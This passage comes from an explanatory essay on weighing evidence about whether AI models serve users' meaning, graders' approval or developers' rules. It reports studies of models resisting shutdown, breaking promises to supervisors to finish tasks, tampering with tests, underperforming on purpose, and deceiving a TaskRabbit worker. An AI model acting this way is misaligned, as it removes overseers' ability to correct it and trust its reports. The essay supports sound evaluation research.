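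Without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim about 71% of the parts that the reference material didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. Mohammadi then added a sentence telling the model to answer "only from the reference material above" and to say so if the material didn't cover something. The rates fell to 0% and 6%.

The high rates before the added sentence don't clearly count against any hypothesis. The original prompt described the model as an advisory assistant and supplied the text but didn't forbid outside knowledge. The user had asked three questions, so a model that followed the prompt literally would answer all of them, and the user probably wanted those answers and would have liked getting them. Whether the extra claims served the user's interests depends on whether they were true, and Mohammadi deliberately counted even true ones as unsupported.

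The low rates afterwards are no better at separating the hypotheses, because they all predict obedience:

- The literal words forbid outside knowledge.
- The developer who wrote the sentence plainly meant it.
- A training grader who checks whether replies follow instructions would reward obedience.
- A person making immigration plans is usually better off with an admitted gap than with a wrong figure.
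- The published rules tell models to follow reasonable instructions from developers.

If the five hypotheses gave obedience probabilities between 0.95 and 0.99, no two of them could differ by a ratio of more than 1.04.

An analyst can't make up for this by counting many uncovered parts. Each run had about 200, and 0.99/0.95 to the power of 200 is about 3,800, but multiplying the ratios this way assumes the parts are independent. They came from only 25 combinations of text and question, each sampled five times. More importantly, 0.99 and 0.95 were guesses, and if the analyst had swapped them, the same replies would have favoured the other hypothesis by 3,800 to 1.

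The added sentence does provide evidence for an auxiliary assumption, that the models are able to leave a gap open. Mohammadi concludes that the original rates reflect what models do when nobody tells them how to use the material, rather than an inability to hold back. If Claude Haiku 4.5 later invents a visa fee in a similar setting, it will be harder to argue that the model was incapable of leaving the fee out.

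This was a small pilot by one author, with 30 cases and two models. The result held when a different judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored the same replies. The rates were 85% and 93% without the added sentence, and 2% and 9% with it.

### Repetition and habit

Repeating a request may add little evidence, because the replies may all fill the gap in the same way. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested three models on programming tasks whose descriptions had been made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. On between 50.3% and 73.0% of the altered tasks from one collection, MBPP, all ten programs that a model wrote behaved identically in tests. For someone trying to infer what the model serves, ten such programs amount to roughly one observation.

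The shared reading often didn't match what the original task required. One task, whose description was incomplete even before it was altered, asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number, while the task's author wanted the largest whole number. This is weak evidence that the model neglected the author's meaning, because nothing in the description pointed to whole numbers. A model that served only the author's meaning could easily have made the same choice.

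Some apparent gap-filling may not be a response to the task. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) interrupted models partway through tasks in three simulated environments and replaced the task description with "xxxx". The models could still see their earlier actions and the results, and could either act or ask for clarification. GPT-5.6 Sol took an ordinary action in 81.3% of its responses in ALFWorld (household tasks), 36.7% in ScienceWorld (simple experiments) and 94.6% in WebShop (online shopping).

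If a shopping agent clicks on a product when the customer's instructions are hidden from it, it can't be following them. It may be continuing a pattern in the earlier actions. The same habit may partly explain its clicks when the instructions are visible, and the rival hypotheses all allow for that habit.

### When a model misses what the user meant

A reply that plainly isn't what the user wanted seems to be evidence against the intended-meaning hypothesis, but its strength depends on how often a model that picks up the meaning still fails to act on it. If such failures are common, a bad reply is weak evidence, even though fewer hypotheses predict it than predict a good one.

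Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied this with pairs of messages from people sharing something they made. Both messages in a pair end with the same words: "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." An earlier sentence shows whether the sender wants recognition ("I'm proud of this one") or criticism ("Be blunt").

Kwon trained a simple classifier to predict the sender's intent from a model's internal state just before the model replied. The classifier was right every time for all six open models, including on phrasings that were not in its training data. A classifier that used only the words of the message did no better than chance. The models' internal states therefore contained information about the sender's intent, though this alone doesn't show that the models used it.

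When the sender wanted recognition, three of the models often gave unrequested feedback anyway. Llama 3.1 8B avoided it only 57% of the time, Qwen2.5 7B 60% and Qwen2.5 3B 65%, while the other three models avoided it between 82% and 93% of the time. Kwon raised the weaker models' rates to between 85% and 98% by adjusting their internal activity along a direction tied to the sender's intent. An explicit instruction raised Qwen2.5 3B's rate from 65% to 93%, but a vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45%.

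These figures can be used to estimate roughly how much evidence one miss provides. Llama offered feedback on 43% of the shares whose senders wanted recognition and 68% of those whose senders wanted criticism. A rival hypothesis is that Llama ignores the sender's wishes and offers feedback at the average of the two rates, about 56%. Suppose Llama offers tips to someone who only wanted to show off a birdhouse.

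If an analyst assumes that a model serving the sender's meaning would fail to act on it only 5% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.56/0.05, or about 11 to 1 against the intended-meaning hypothesis. If such a model fails 43% of the time, the ratio is 0.56/0.43, or about 1.3 to 1. Nearly all the apparent evidence came from assuming that a model would act on whatever meaning it had recognized.

The second calculation is only an illustration, because its failure rate comes from the replies under test. Excusing every failure would be too generous, because a model that encoded the sender's meaning but always ignored it would not be serving that meaning. Llama isn't such a model. It offered feedback 1.6 times as often to people who wanted it as to people who didn't, and for the two weaker Qwen models the ratio was about two.

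The same miss could even support another hypothesis. Kwon doesn't claim that holding back feedback is always right, and a tip about sealing the roof might be good for the birdhouse and its owner. The study is also limited to invented messages, short replies and fairly small models, and the failure was weaker or absent in the larger ones.

Models' tendency not to ask questions may have a similar explanation. According to *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models can to some extent recognize that a question is ambiguous when asked to judge it, but their ordinary answers often don't reflect this. Giving them retrieved documents makes them even less likely to ask for clarification. So if a model writes the landlord letter without asking for the date, an observer can't conclude that it failed to notice the date was missing.

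### What training can and cannot select

Training is another reason the hypotheses predict the same behaviour on ordinary requests. Graders reward replies, but on most requests the same reply serves the user's meaning, pleases the grader and follows the developer's rules, so rewarding it does little to favour one of these targets over the others.

In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the *behavioral selection model*, in which a language model's behaviour comes from many patterns of computation that gain or lose influence during training. A pattern gains influence when it leads to behaviour that training reinforces. What the pattern is for matters only through its effect on that behaviour. If one pattern tracks what the user means, another tracks what the grader rewards, and both produce the same polite letter, the reward for the letter strengthens both.

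Suppose the grader-tracking pattern starts with twice the influence of the meaning-tracking one, and the two behave identically on 990 of 1,000 training requests. If each of those 990 requests multiplies both patterns' influence by the same factor, the ratio stays at 2 to 1. On the other ten, the grader mistakenly scores flattery above what the user meant, and each mistake multiplies the grader-tracking pattern's relative influence by 1.2. These ten requests raise the ratio to 2 × 1.2¹⁰, or about 12 to 1.

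In this example, the final ratio depends on the starting influence and on a few unusual requests. An observer who sees only polite letters learns about neither. The grader's mistakes also bias the result in a predictable direction, because a pattern that tracks the grader also tracks its mistakes.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) also says that a reward-seeking model, which conditions its behaviour on what a grader rewards, is typically "behaviorally indistinguishable" from one that follows the developer's intent. Their behaviour differs when the model believes that the developer and the grader want different things. The paper adds that reward-seeking can depend on context. A model may rely on rough ideas of what satisfies users in ordinary chat, yet reason explicitly about graders when a task resembles its training tasks. A hundred good letters to landlords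 would then be weak evidence of how the model handles a coding task.

When the replies carry so little weight, the conclusion depends mostly on prior probabilities. Suppose 20 independent replies each favour intended meaning over a training grader's approval by a ratio of 1.02, for a combined ratio of about 1.5. A reader who started with a probability of 10% for intended meaning would end at 14%, while one who started at 80% would end at 86%. Both would probably make more progress by finding out which mistakes the graders made, and how often, than by reading another 20 similar replies.

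### Anecdotes and the replies nobody reports

Some replies have large ratios, and people tend to share those. In the landlord table, praise for the tenant favoured the approval hypothesis over user interest by 7 to 1. But a screenshot of such a letter is weaker evidence of flattery the more letters somebody looked through to find it.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that this problem affects research on *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers or users don't want. The paper compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Researchers collected many such stories without working out how often apt combinations would occur by chance. The case for ape language collapsed after Herb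 Terrace recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting him.

A story about a model can also lose important details as people repeat it. In one example, GPT-4 deceived a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had operated the browser for the model. Those facts change how probable the behaviour was under each hypothesis.

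The landlord letter illustrates how selection affects a ratio. A letter contains praise with probability 0.35 under the approval hypothesis and 0.05 under user interest. Suppose someone generates n independent letters and posts one with praise if there is one. A reader who sees the post learns only that at least one of the n letters contained praise, which has probability 1 − 0.65ⁿ under approval and 1 − 0.95ⁿ under user interest.

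| Letters searched | Ratio for approval over user interest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 1.01 |

If the screenshot came from a search through 100 letters, it is almost no evidence for one hypothesis over the other, because the search would almost certainly have turned up one like it under either. A reader who doesn't know how many letters were searched can't tell which row applies.

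Posting more examples makes the error worse. If five of the 100 letters contain praise and the person posts all five, a reader who treats them as the only observations will multiply five 7s together and get 16,807 to 1 in favour of approval. But each of the 95 letters without praise favours user interest by 0.95/0.65, or about 1.5 to 1, so all 100 letters together favour user interest by roughly 270 billion to 1. The size of that figure depends on invented probabilities and on treating the letters as independent, but five letters in 100 is the rate that the user-interest hypothesis predicted.

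Summerfield and colleagues recommend that researchers who describe a striking example also report how often the behaviour occurred and under what circumstances. A researcher who generated all the replies can do this. It is harder when a million people each send one request and a few post the replies they got. None of them has searched for anything or left anything out, but the posted replies are still a selection, and nobody has counted the rest.

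## How strong is the evidence when the hypotheses disagree?

Researchers can write requests for which the hypotheses predict different replies and count every reply, rather than wait for a revealing one to turn up. In one group of experiments, researchers gave models two conflicting orders without saying which took priority. In another, they taught models that two authorities wanted opposite things, then set tasks that left the choice open.

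### Finishing the task or allowing the shutdown

Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Some models interfered with the shutdown to keep working. OpenAI's o3 did this often, and sometimes did it even when its instructions had told it in advance to comply with the shutdown.

The gap here is which of the two orders has priority. The model may have put the maths first because that was the job it had been given (task completion), or because it values its own continued operation (self-preservation). Self-preservation is not one of the five target hypotheses, but an observer can compare it with task completion in the same way.

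Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment, mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model requests problems one at a time and submits all its answers at the end. The third problem comes with a notice that the next request will shut the machine down, so a model that carries on as instructed can't submit its answers. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to request another problem. They ran each version 1,000 times.

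| Version | Runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Instructions warn of a shutdown and say to comply | 84% |
| Instructions say that shutdown has priority | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the notice comes after the answers are in | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, with 500 runs each.

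The 7% compliance rate makes Gemini look more defiant than it was, because runs in which the model tried to submit its answers early counted as non-compliant, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage. In any case, both explanations predict a low rate. Whether the model's goal was to finish the maths or to keep running, it had a reason not to request the next problem, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

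The explanations can make different predictions when the instructions state the priority. Task completion predicts full compliance, since the maths no longer comes first. The self-preservation prediction depends on how strong the drive is. If a self-preserving model defied the clarified instructions in 5% of runs, the chance that it would comply in all 1,000 runs would be less than 1 in 10²². If it defied them once in 1,000 runs on average, that chance would be 37%, and the likelihood ratio in favour of task completion would be only 2.7. If the drive always gave way to explicit instructions, the ratio would be 1. The experiment therefore all but rules out a strong drive in this setting but provides little evidence against a weak one.

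A thousand runs of one prompt measure only the response to that prompt. Some resistance remained after Palisade clarified its instructions. When Google DeepMind tested Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment, they were less effective at reducing resistance than DeepMind's prompts. A self-preserving model might resist when the wording is less firm, but a model focused on finishing its task might also resist if the wording was ambiguous, so the remaining resistance does little to favour one explanation over the other.

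The last version in the table is a better test because it adds no instruction about priority. A model that values its own operation has as much reason not to comply after the maths as during it. If that value had caused most of the non-compliance under the original instructions, some should have appeared in this version too, but none did.

Gemini's written reasoning is also consistent with the task-completion hypothesis. In every run with the warning where it failed to comply, its reasoning mentioned needing to finish the task or avoid losing its progress. In 89% of those runs, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. A commenter on the write-up still found the resistance strange, since someone told to let a stranger take their pen during a maths quiz wouldn't hide the pen. One of the researchers replied that an escape room was a closer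 comparison. A player who hears that taking the key will end the game may well assume the announcement is part of the puzzle. If Gemini interpreted the notice that way, its resistance is weak evidence that it disregarded what the user meant.

### Whether task completion is reassuring

Another commenter objected that the behaviour is worrying because it serves task completion. Staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so a capable system may resist shutdown even if it doesn't value survival itself, an argument known as *instrumental convergence*. On this view, clearer instructions fix one instance of the problem and show only that explicit orders currently influence models more than this reasoning does.

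A member of the Google DeepMind team replied that it matters where the goal comes from. If a model takes its goal from the prompt, its developer can add a constraint to the prompt, such as a rule that shutdown always comes first, and expect the model to respect it. If the model has its own goal that persists across conversations, the constraint may fail. The objector answered that a model that concluded anew in every conversation that it should avoid shutdown would be about as dangerous as one with a lasting goal.

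The objector guessed that a general order to obey the user's intent would not stop the resistance. The researcher agreed on this point, because in such a strange situation the model doesn't know what the user intends. If that is right, telling the model to follow the user's intent can't fill the gap in its instructions.

The reply is right that these runs give little reason to believe in a survival drive. It is less reassuring about safety, because someone who hasn't foreseen a conflict between two instructions won't write the sentence that resolves it. Google DeepMind describes the results as a sign of accident risk from ambiguous instructions.

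### Teaching a model what its grader prefers

The approval hypothesis is harder to test by rewording a prompt when the judge is a training grader, because a model that reads in its prompt what the grader wants may disbelieve it or suspect a test. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* by training beliefs about what the grader wants into the model. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for safety.

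The main tests use gaps in programming tasks. For example, a request for a Python function that picks out the names beginning with "A" doesn't specify whether to build the list in a single expression (a list comprehension) or step by step in a for-loop. It also doesn't specify single or double quotes, or whether the program should handle errors or stop at once. These are matters of style with no correct answer, so little favors one option over another except the model's habits and its estimate of what somebody wants.

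To teach the model about one preference of one authority, the researchers generated about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals, written as if the preference were real, and trained the model further on them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper, explains that the documents describe only what the authorities prefer. If the documents had also shown AI models following those preferences, the model under study could simply have imitated that behavior.

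The documents covered four authorities: the grader, users of AI coding assistants in general, OpenAI's leadership, and an invented European Union law used as a control.

### Why one copy isn't enough

Suppose the researchers had taught a single copy of a model that its grader rewards comprehensions, and it then wrote more of them. It might be pleasing the grader, or it might have concluded that users must like comprehensions too and be serving the users. The researchers call this second possibility *belief transfer*, and it ruined their early trials. One model organism, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that EU law called for comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, so it wrote comprehensions. The organisms changed their style by about the same amount whichever authority the documents named.

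The final design therefore uses two authorities with conflicting preferences. For example, the model might learn from the documents that the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops. If it then writes comprehensions, it can no longer be doing so for the users.

A single copy with these beliefs would still leave a problem. If it wrote comprehensions 80% of the time, that could be its habit. So the researchers teach a second copy the reverse, that the grader wants loops and users want comprehensions. If the second copy writes comprehensions 30% of the time, the beliefs account for a difference of 50 percentage points. For any feature f, such as comprehensions,

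grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f and the other authority prefers the opposite − rate of f when the preferences are reversed

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The noisy-choice formula from earlier shows what the comparison removes. Let h be the log odds of a comprehension from habit alone, g the value the model puts on doing what the grader prefers, and u the value it puts on doing what users prefer. Then

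log odds in the first copy = h + b(g − u)

log odds in the second copy = h − b(g − u)

and the difference between them is 2b(g − u). Habit has dropped out. The researchers often report the gap in log odds, for the separate reason that a rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

The calculation assumes that both copies have the same habits and remember what they learned equally well. A gap of zero could mean that the model values the two authorities equally, cares about neither, or failed to recall the documents while writing code.

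### What happened during o3's training

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. All four came from a reinforcement learning run in the lineage of OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every pair of authorities, every style feature and both directions.

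Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap between the grader and each of the other three authorities grew from the first checkpoint to the last. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* gives a probability of 1.000, to three decimal places, that each of these average gaps increased. The gaps between the other authorities changed less, although the one between users and EU law probably grew too (0.98). Results varied across the sets of tasks, and on coding tasks that came with an ethical dilemma, the probability that the gap between the grader and users had grown was only 0.17.

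In a second experiment, the researchers taught new copies of the model about honesty instead of style. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

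| Checkpoint | Taught that the grader rewards completion | Taught that the grader rewards honesty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 1.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 9.7 |

Each rate comes from about 300 runs, so sampling error alone would allow a ratio of roughly 1.3 to 2.1 for the early checkpoint and 7 to 14 for the late one. The difference was also small early and large late in a test where the model was under pressure to falsify a report.

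### What the ratio of 9.7 compares

Each ratio in the table divides the probability of a broken promise under one taught belief by its probability under the other. If someone mixed up the labels on the two late copies, a single broken promise would favour the hypothesis that a copy had learned that the grader rewards completion, rather than honesty, by 9.7 to 1. A kept promise would favour the honesty hypothesis by 0.91/0.13, or 7 to 1. For the early copies, the ratios would be only 1.7 for a broken promise and 1.3 for a kept one.

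Nobody had mixed up the labels, so the researchers already knew the answer to the question these ratios can be used to answer. The ratios also measure how much the model's honesty depended on its beliefs about the two authorities. To infer the model's target from them, we need to know how often a model with each target would break the promise in each condition.

The pattern each hypothesis predicts is easy to work out. A model that sought the grader's approval would break the promise often in the first condition and rarely in the second, and a model that served OpenAI's leadership would do the opposite. A model that cared only about finishing tasks would break it in both conditions. One that valued honesty for its own sake would keep it in both. The late checkpoint's rates fit the first pattern and clearly conflict with the other three. How strongly they favour the grader hypothesis depends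 on the missing probabilities.

Before any teaching, the late checkpoint already broke its promise about as often as the copy that learned the grader rewards completion, so the large change came from the opposite lesson. At the early checkpoint, both lessons lowered the rate well below its starting level. The researchers suspect that reading so many documents about honesty made both copies more honest. That should affect the two copies similarly, so comparing them is still valid, but neither rate measures how often the original model would break a promise.

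### Models that had learned to cheat

If the grader gap measures reward-seeking, it should be larger in a model that has learned to cheat for reward. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had independently trained two models on coding problems by rewarding any solution that passed the automatic tests, and both learned to cheat by tampering with the tests.

The model built on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had an average grader gap for comprehensions of 86 points, compared with 33 in the ordinary model. For the model built on Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points, compared with 2. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that Redwood already had the impression that the gpt-oss-120b model had absorbed its training more deeply, and the researchers count this agreement as mild support for the measure.

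A gap in percentage points sets only a minimum for the likelihood ratio. With a gap of 86 points, the lower rate can't be above 14%, so a response must be at least 7.1 times as probable under one belief as under the other. With a gap of 33 points, the rates could be 100% and 67%, a ratio of only 1.5, or 34% and 1%, a ratio of 34. Anyone who wants to use such results as evidence therefore needs both rates.

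### How organisms could supply the missing likelihoods

To check the method, the researchers also trained three model organisms from gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. They put the model in a workspace whose documents contained conflicting requests from these three parties, and told it whose side to take. They kept the runs in which it obeyed, rewrote its reasoning so that pleasing the chosen party appeared to be its own aim, and trained on the result.

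On new conflicts of the same kind, the grader organism sided with the grader 67% of the time, the user organism with the users 72%, and the leadership organism with the leadership 70%, in 54 cases each. These rates estimate the kind of probability that a target hypothesis needs. For each organism, at most 98% of actions matched one of the authorities. Since the user organism sided with the users in 72% of cases, it can have sided with the grader in at most 26%. An action on the grader's side therefore favours the grader organism over the user organism by at least 0.67/0.26, or about 2.6 to 1.

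The extra training on documents made the organisms side with their own authority less often, only 37% to 46% of the time. That was still about three times as often as they sided with either of the other authorities, so the ratio at that stage would be around 3, which is no stronger evidence than the warning in the first landlord example.

The same approach could give likelihoods for the coding tasks. On short Python problems, the grader organism had an 81-point gap against users. The table splits that gap into two rates and adds a row for the user organism. All the figures except the 81 points are invented.

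| Rate of comprehensions | Grader wants comprehensions, users want loops | Grader wants loops, users want comprehensions |
|---|---|---|
| Grader organism | .90 | .09 |
| User organism | .25 | .70 |

Suppose an unfamiliar model goes through the same procedure. Its first copy writes a comprehension, which favours the grader as the target by .90/.25, or 3.6. Its second copy writes a loop, which favours the grader by .91/.30, or 3.0. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 11, and this time the result compares targets.

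Nobody has yet done this calculation for o3, and the existing organisms couldn't support it. They were built from a different model, with its own habits and memory for documents, and the researchers tested them on coding style, not on promises. Estimating the likelihoods for the promise test would require organisms built from an o3 checkpoint, or at least evidence that organisms built from different models behave alike.

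The user organism was also unreliable. It favoured users on short Python problems, as expected, but on the other three sets of coding tasks its average gap slightly favoured the grader. A model trained to please users might therefore show a small grader gap on those tasks, so such a gap is only weak evidence against the user as target. The researchers attribute the problem to this particular organism, because the original model already favoured the grader, the user organism had learned its role least well, and more varied training data had been shrinking the problem. Training did move the organism towards users on all four sets, compared with the original model.

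This is a good reason to trust changes in the gap more than its absolute size. If the documents about the grader are more convincing than those about users, every model will seem to favour the grader. But that can't explain why a late checkpoint favours it more than an early one, unless training also changed which documents the model finds convincing.

In a list of open problems published after the study, Apollo Research notes that each organism provided only one bit of information, namely whether the method recovered the trained ranking. On the short Python problems, the method recovered all three rankings. A method that named one of the three authorities at random for each organism would succeed on all three 1 time in 27, so the result favours a working method over a random one by at most 27 to 1. The result also rules out a method that always names the grader.

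### Limits of the o3 results

The checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. They also come from a single training run. Extending the method to finished models may be difficult, because training on documents can undo some of a model's safety training. Apollo Research's list suggests that if a released model broke its promises after training on documents, the result might show only that its safety training had weakened.

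Teaching can have other side effects. The researchers never compared the taught and original models on a broad range of unrelated requests, so they can't rule out further changes in behaviour. In one case, Apollo Research tried to teach Kimi K2.5 that scoring too well on a test of its abilities would lead to those abilities being removed. The model sometimes reasoned that they had already been removed and that it could no longer do well, so it did badly on purpose.

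The grader gap also depends on how often the model recalls the documents. A model that obeyed the grader whenever it recalled them, but did so in only one task out of five, would show a gap of 20 points. Better recall could therefore explain why the gap grew between the early and late o3 checkpoints. Among the runs with the longest reasoning on ten of the task sets, the share that mentioned the taught preferences rose from about 1% to 11%. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* tests this explanation by keeping only the runs in which the model recalled the preferences correctly. The average gap still very probably grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each pairing. But on those ten sets the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early runs, so it is unclear how much of the growth came from better recall.

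The authorities in the study don't quite match the target hypotheses either. The "users" are programmers in general, whereas the intended-meaning and user-interest hypotheses concern the person who sent the request. The opinions about quotation marks invented for OpenAI's leadership are a poor substitute for the published rules in the developer-values hypothesis. The paper names the *Model Spec* as an authority that might influence the model more than the grader does. The results therefore favour the grader over these particular rivals, but a model could still rank something else above all of them.

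Even if the late checkpoint pursues its grader's approval, the study doesn't show why. The model might value approval as an end in itself, or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its own goals. Both versions predict the same behaviour while a grader is present, so the likelihood ratio between them is about 1. Apollo Research thinks that present models mostly treat approval as an end. It proposes testing this by teaching one copy of a model that graders have power over whether it achieves its long-term goals, and another copy that they have none. The two copies should behave differently only if the model used approval as a means.

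Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds the possibilities that a model wants each of its actions reinforced, rather than a high reward for the whole task, or that it wants to be deployed whether or not it is rewarded. A model that wanted deployment, and believed that pleasing the grader led to it, might break its promise in the first condition and keep it in the second, as the late checkpoint mostly did.

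## How many discriminating cases are needed?

A *discriminating case* is a request for which two target hypotheses assign clearly different probabilities to the possible completions. Even a good one rarely settles much by itself. When a model organism sided with the grader, that action favoured the grader organism over the user organism by at least 2.6 to 1, which would leave many readers unconvinced. But the weights of independent cases add up, so an observer who has written down what each hypothesis predicts can estimate in advance how many cases they will need to reach a conclusion.

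After n independent cases, the total weight of evidence is on average n times the average weight per case (the weight expected from one case if a given hypothesis is true). Setting that total equal to the logarithm of the ratio the observer wants gives a rule of thumb:

cases needed ≈ log(wanted ratio) / average weight per case

Both quantities have to be in the same unit. In decibans, a ratio of 20 is 13 and a ratio of 100 is 20.

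Suppose a completion is yes-or-no, such as whether a letter contains a warning, and "yes" has a probability of .7 under one hypothesis and .3 under its rival. Each "yes" adds 3.7 decibans for the first hypothesis, and each "no" subtracts 3.7. If the first hypothesis is true, the average gain is .7 × 3.7 − .3 × 3.7, or about 1.5 decibans per case, so reaching a ratio of 100 (20 decibans) takes about 14 cases. The table gives the same calculation for other pairs of probabilities, rounded up to whole cases.

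| Probability of "yes" under each hypothesis | Average weight per case (decibans) | Cases for 20 to 1 | Cases for 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .9 and .1 | 7.6 | 2 | 3 |
| .7 and .3 | 1.5 | 9 | 14 |
| .6 and .4 | 0.35 | 37 | 57 |
| .55 and .45 | 0.087 | 150 | 230 |

Halving the gap between the two probabilities roughly quadruples the number of cases needed. Raising the required ratio has a much smaller effect, because the number of cases grows with the logarithm of the ratio. An observer who starts at even odds and wants to be 95% sure needs a ratio of 19, which takes 9 cases if the probabilities are .7 and .3. A sceptic who starts at odds of 1 to 9 needs a ratio of 171 to be equally sure, which takes 16 cases.

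*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes the same point about red-team tests, in which people or programs try to provoke harmful output. If a team succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one, a single failed attempt favours "safe" by 9 to 1, and three independent failures take the ratio past 100 to 1. If the success rates are 90% and 85%, five independent failures give only about 7.6 to 1. So an observer usually learns more by finding a request on which the hypotheses predict clearly different responses than by sending more requests on which their predictions are similar.

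### The rule gives an average

A study that uses the number of cases in the table can easily miss its target. With 14 cases at .7 against .3, the ratio reaches 100 only if at least ten completions are "yes", which has a 58% chance of happening even when the favoured hypothesis is true. With 30 cases, the chance of reaching 100 is 92%. Anyone who has to fix the number of cases in advance should probably plan for about twice what the rule gives.

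The difference between a good result and a typical one is larger for rare replies. Kaur calculates that 915 prompts with no harmful replies would favour a harm rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by 100 to 1. The calculation is correct, but a model with a harm rate of 0.5% has only about a 1% chance of producing no harmful replies in 915 prompts. By the rule of thumb, reaching 100 to 1 would typically take about 3,000 prompts.

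Most ordinary requests don't discriminate between the hypotheses. If 5% of requests discriminate at .7 against .3 and the rest have a ratio of exactly 1, the average weight per request falls to a twentieth, and the observer needs about 270 requests instead of 14. The 256 or so non-discriminating requests must also be as neutral as the observer assumes. If the observer's probabilities were off by 2% on each of them, always in the same direction, those requests alone would produce a ratio of about 160. It is safer to leave them out and write 14 discriminating cases.

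### The closest pair sets the cost

The invented probabilities for the landlord letter show how the number of cases needed varies between rivals. Suppose the user-interest hypothesis is true and the observer has a supply of independent requests with the same probabilities as the landlord letter.

| Rival to user interest | Average weight per case (decibans) | Cases for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Literal instruction | 4.7 | 3 |
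| User's approval | 1.4 | 10 |
| Intended meaning | 1.2 | 11 |
| Developer values | 0.11 | 118 |

About 11 requests would typically put user interest ahead of three of its rivals by 20 to 1 or more. The remaining 107 would mainly separate it from developer values. If developer values were the true hypothesis, separating it from user interest would take about 116 requests.

An observer who can't run 118 cases can stop after a dozen and report that the model serves either the user's interests or its developer's rules. That is enough for many purposes. Otherwise, the observer can write new requests for which the two hypotheses predict different responses.

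### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

The observer doesn't have to fix the number of cases beforehand. Abraham Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, gave a method for deciding after each observation whether to go on, now known as the *sequential probability ratio test*. To compare hypothesis A with hypothesis B, the observer first chooses two error rates: a, the acceptable chance of accepting A when B is true, and b, the acceptable chance of accepting B when A is true. These fix two thresholds for the likelihood ratio of A over B:

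upper threshold = (1 − b) / a

lower threshold = b / (1 − a)

After each case, the observer multiplies the running ratio by the new case's ratio. The observer stops and accepts A if the result is at or above the upper threshold, stops and accepts B if it is at or below the lower threshold, and otherwise sends another request.

With both error rates at 5%, the thresholds are 19 (.95/.05) and 1/19 (.05/.95), or +12.8 and −12.8 decibans. If A is true, the test ends at the upper threshold about 95% of the time and at the lower about 5%, so the final weight averages .95 × 12.8 − .05 × 12.8, or 11.5 decibans. At .7 against .3, each case adds about 1.5 decibans on average, so the test should take about 8 cases.

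That figure assumes that the ratio lands exactly on a threshold. But each case multiplies or divides the ratio by 7/3, so the test ends when one answer leads the other by four, at a ratio of about 30 in favor of the leading answer. The exact average is 9.3 cases, and the error rate is 3.3% instead of 5%. Taking the majority answer from a fixed number of cases would require 19 cases to match that error rate. The sequential test therefore needs about half as many cases on average, although it needs more than 19 about 7% of the time. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, of all tests with the same error rates, this one needs the fewest cases on average.

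The test assumes that one of the two hypotheses is right. If a model produces the completion half the time, as one with mixed targets might, the lead takes 16 cases on average to reach four, and the test is equally likely to accept A or B. An observer should therefore compare the overall rate of "yes" with both predictions, and set a maximum number of cases after which the verdict is "undecided".

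Sequential methods are already in use on language models. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses Wald's test to calculate how many tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) are needed to tell which of two models predicts text better. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing an item once the estimate of the model's score is precise enough. In nine test settings with about 2,000 planned trials each, the tool would have cut the number of trials by 57% to 97% and produced nearly the same scores. It measures a score, so an observer comparing target hypotheses would need a different stopping rule, but the savings suggest that fixed numbers of repetitions often waste effort.

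### How often a false hypothesis can win

Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* that someone who checks an ordinary significance test after every batch, and acts on the result, will get false positives more often than the test's stated error rate. They correct for this by using stricter thresholds and fixing the number of checks in advance.

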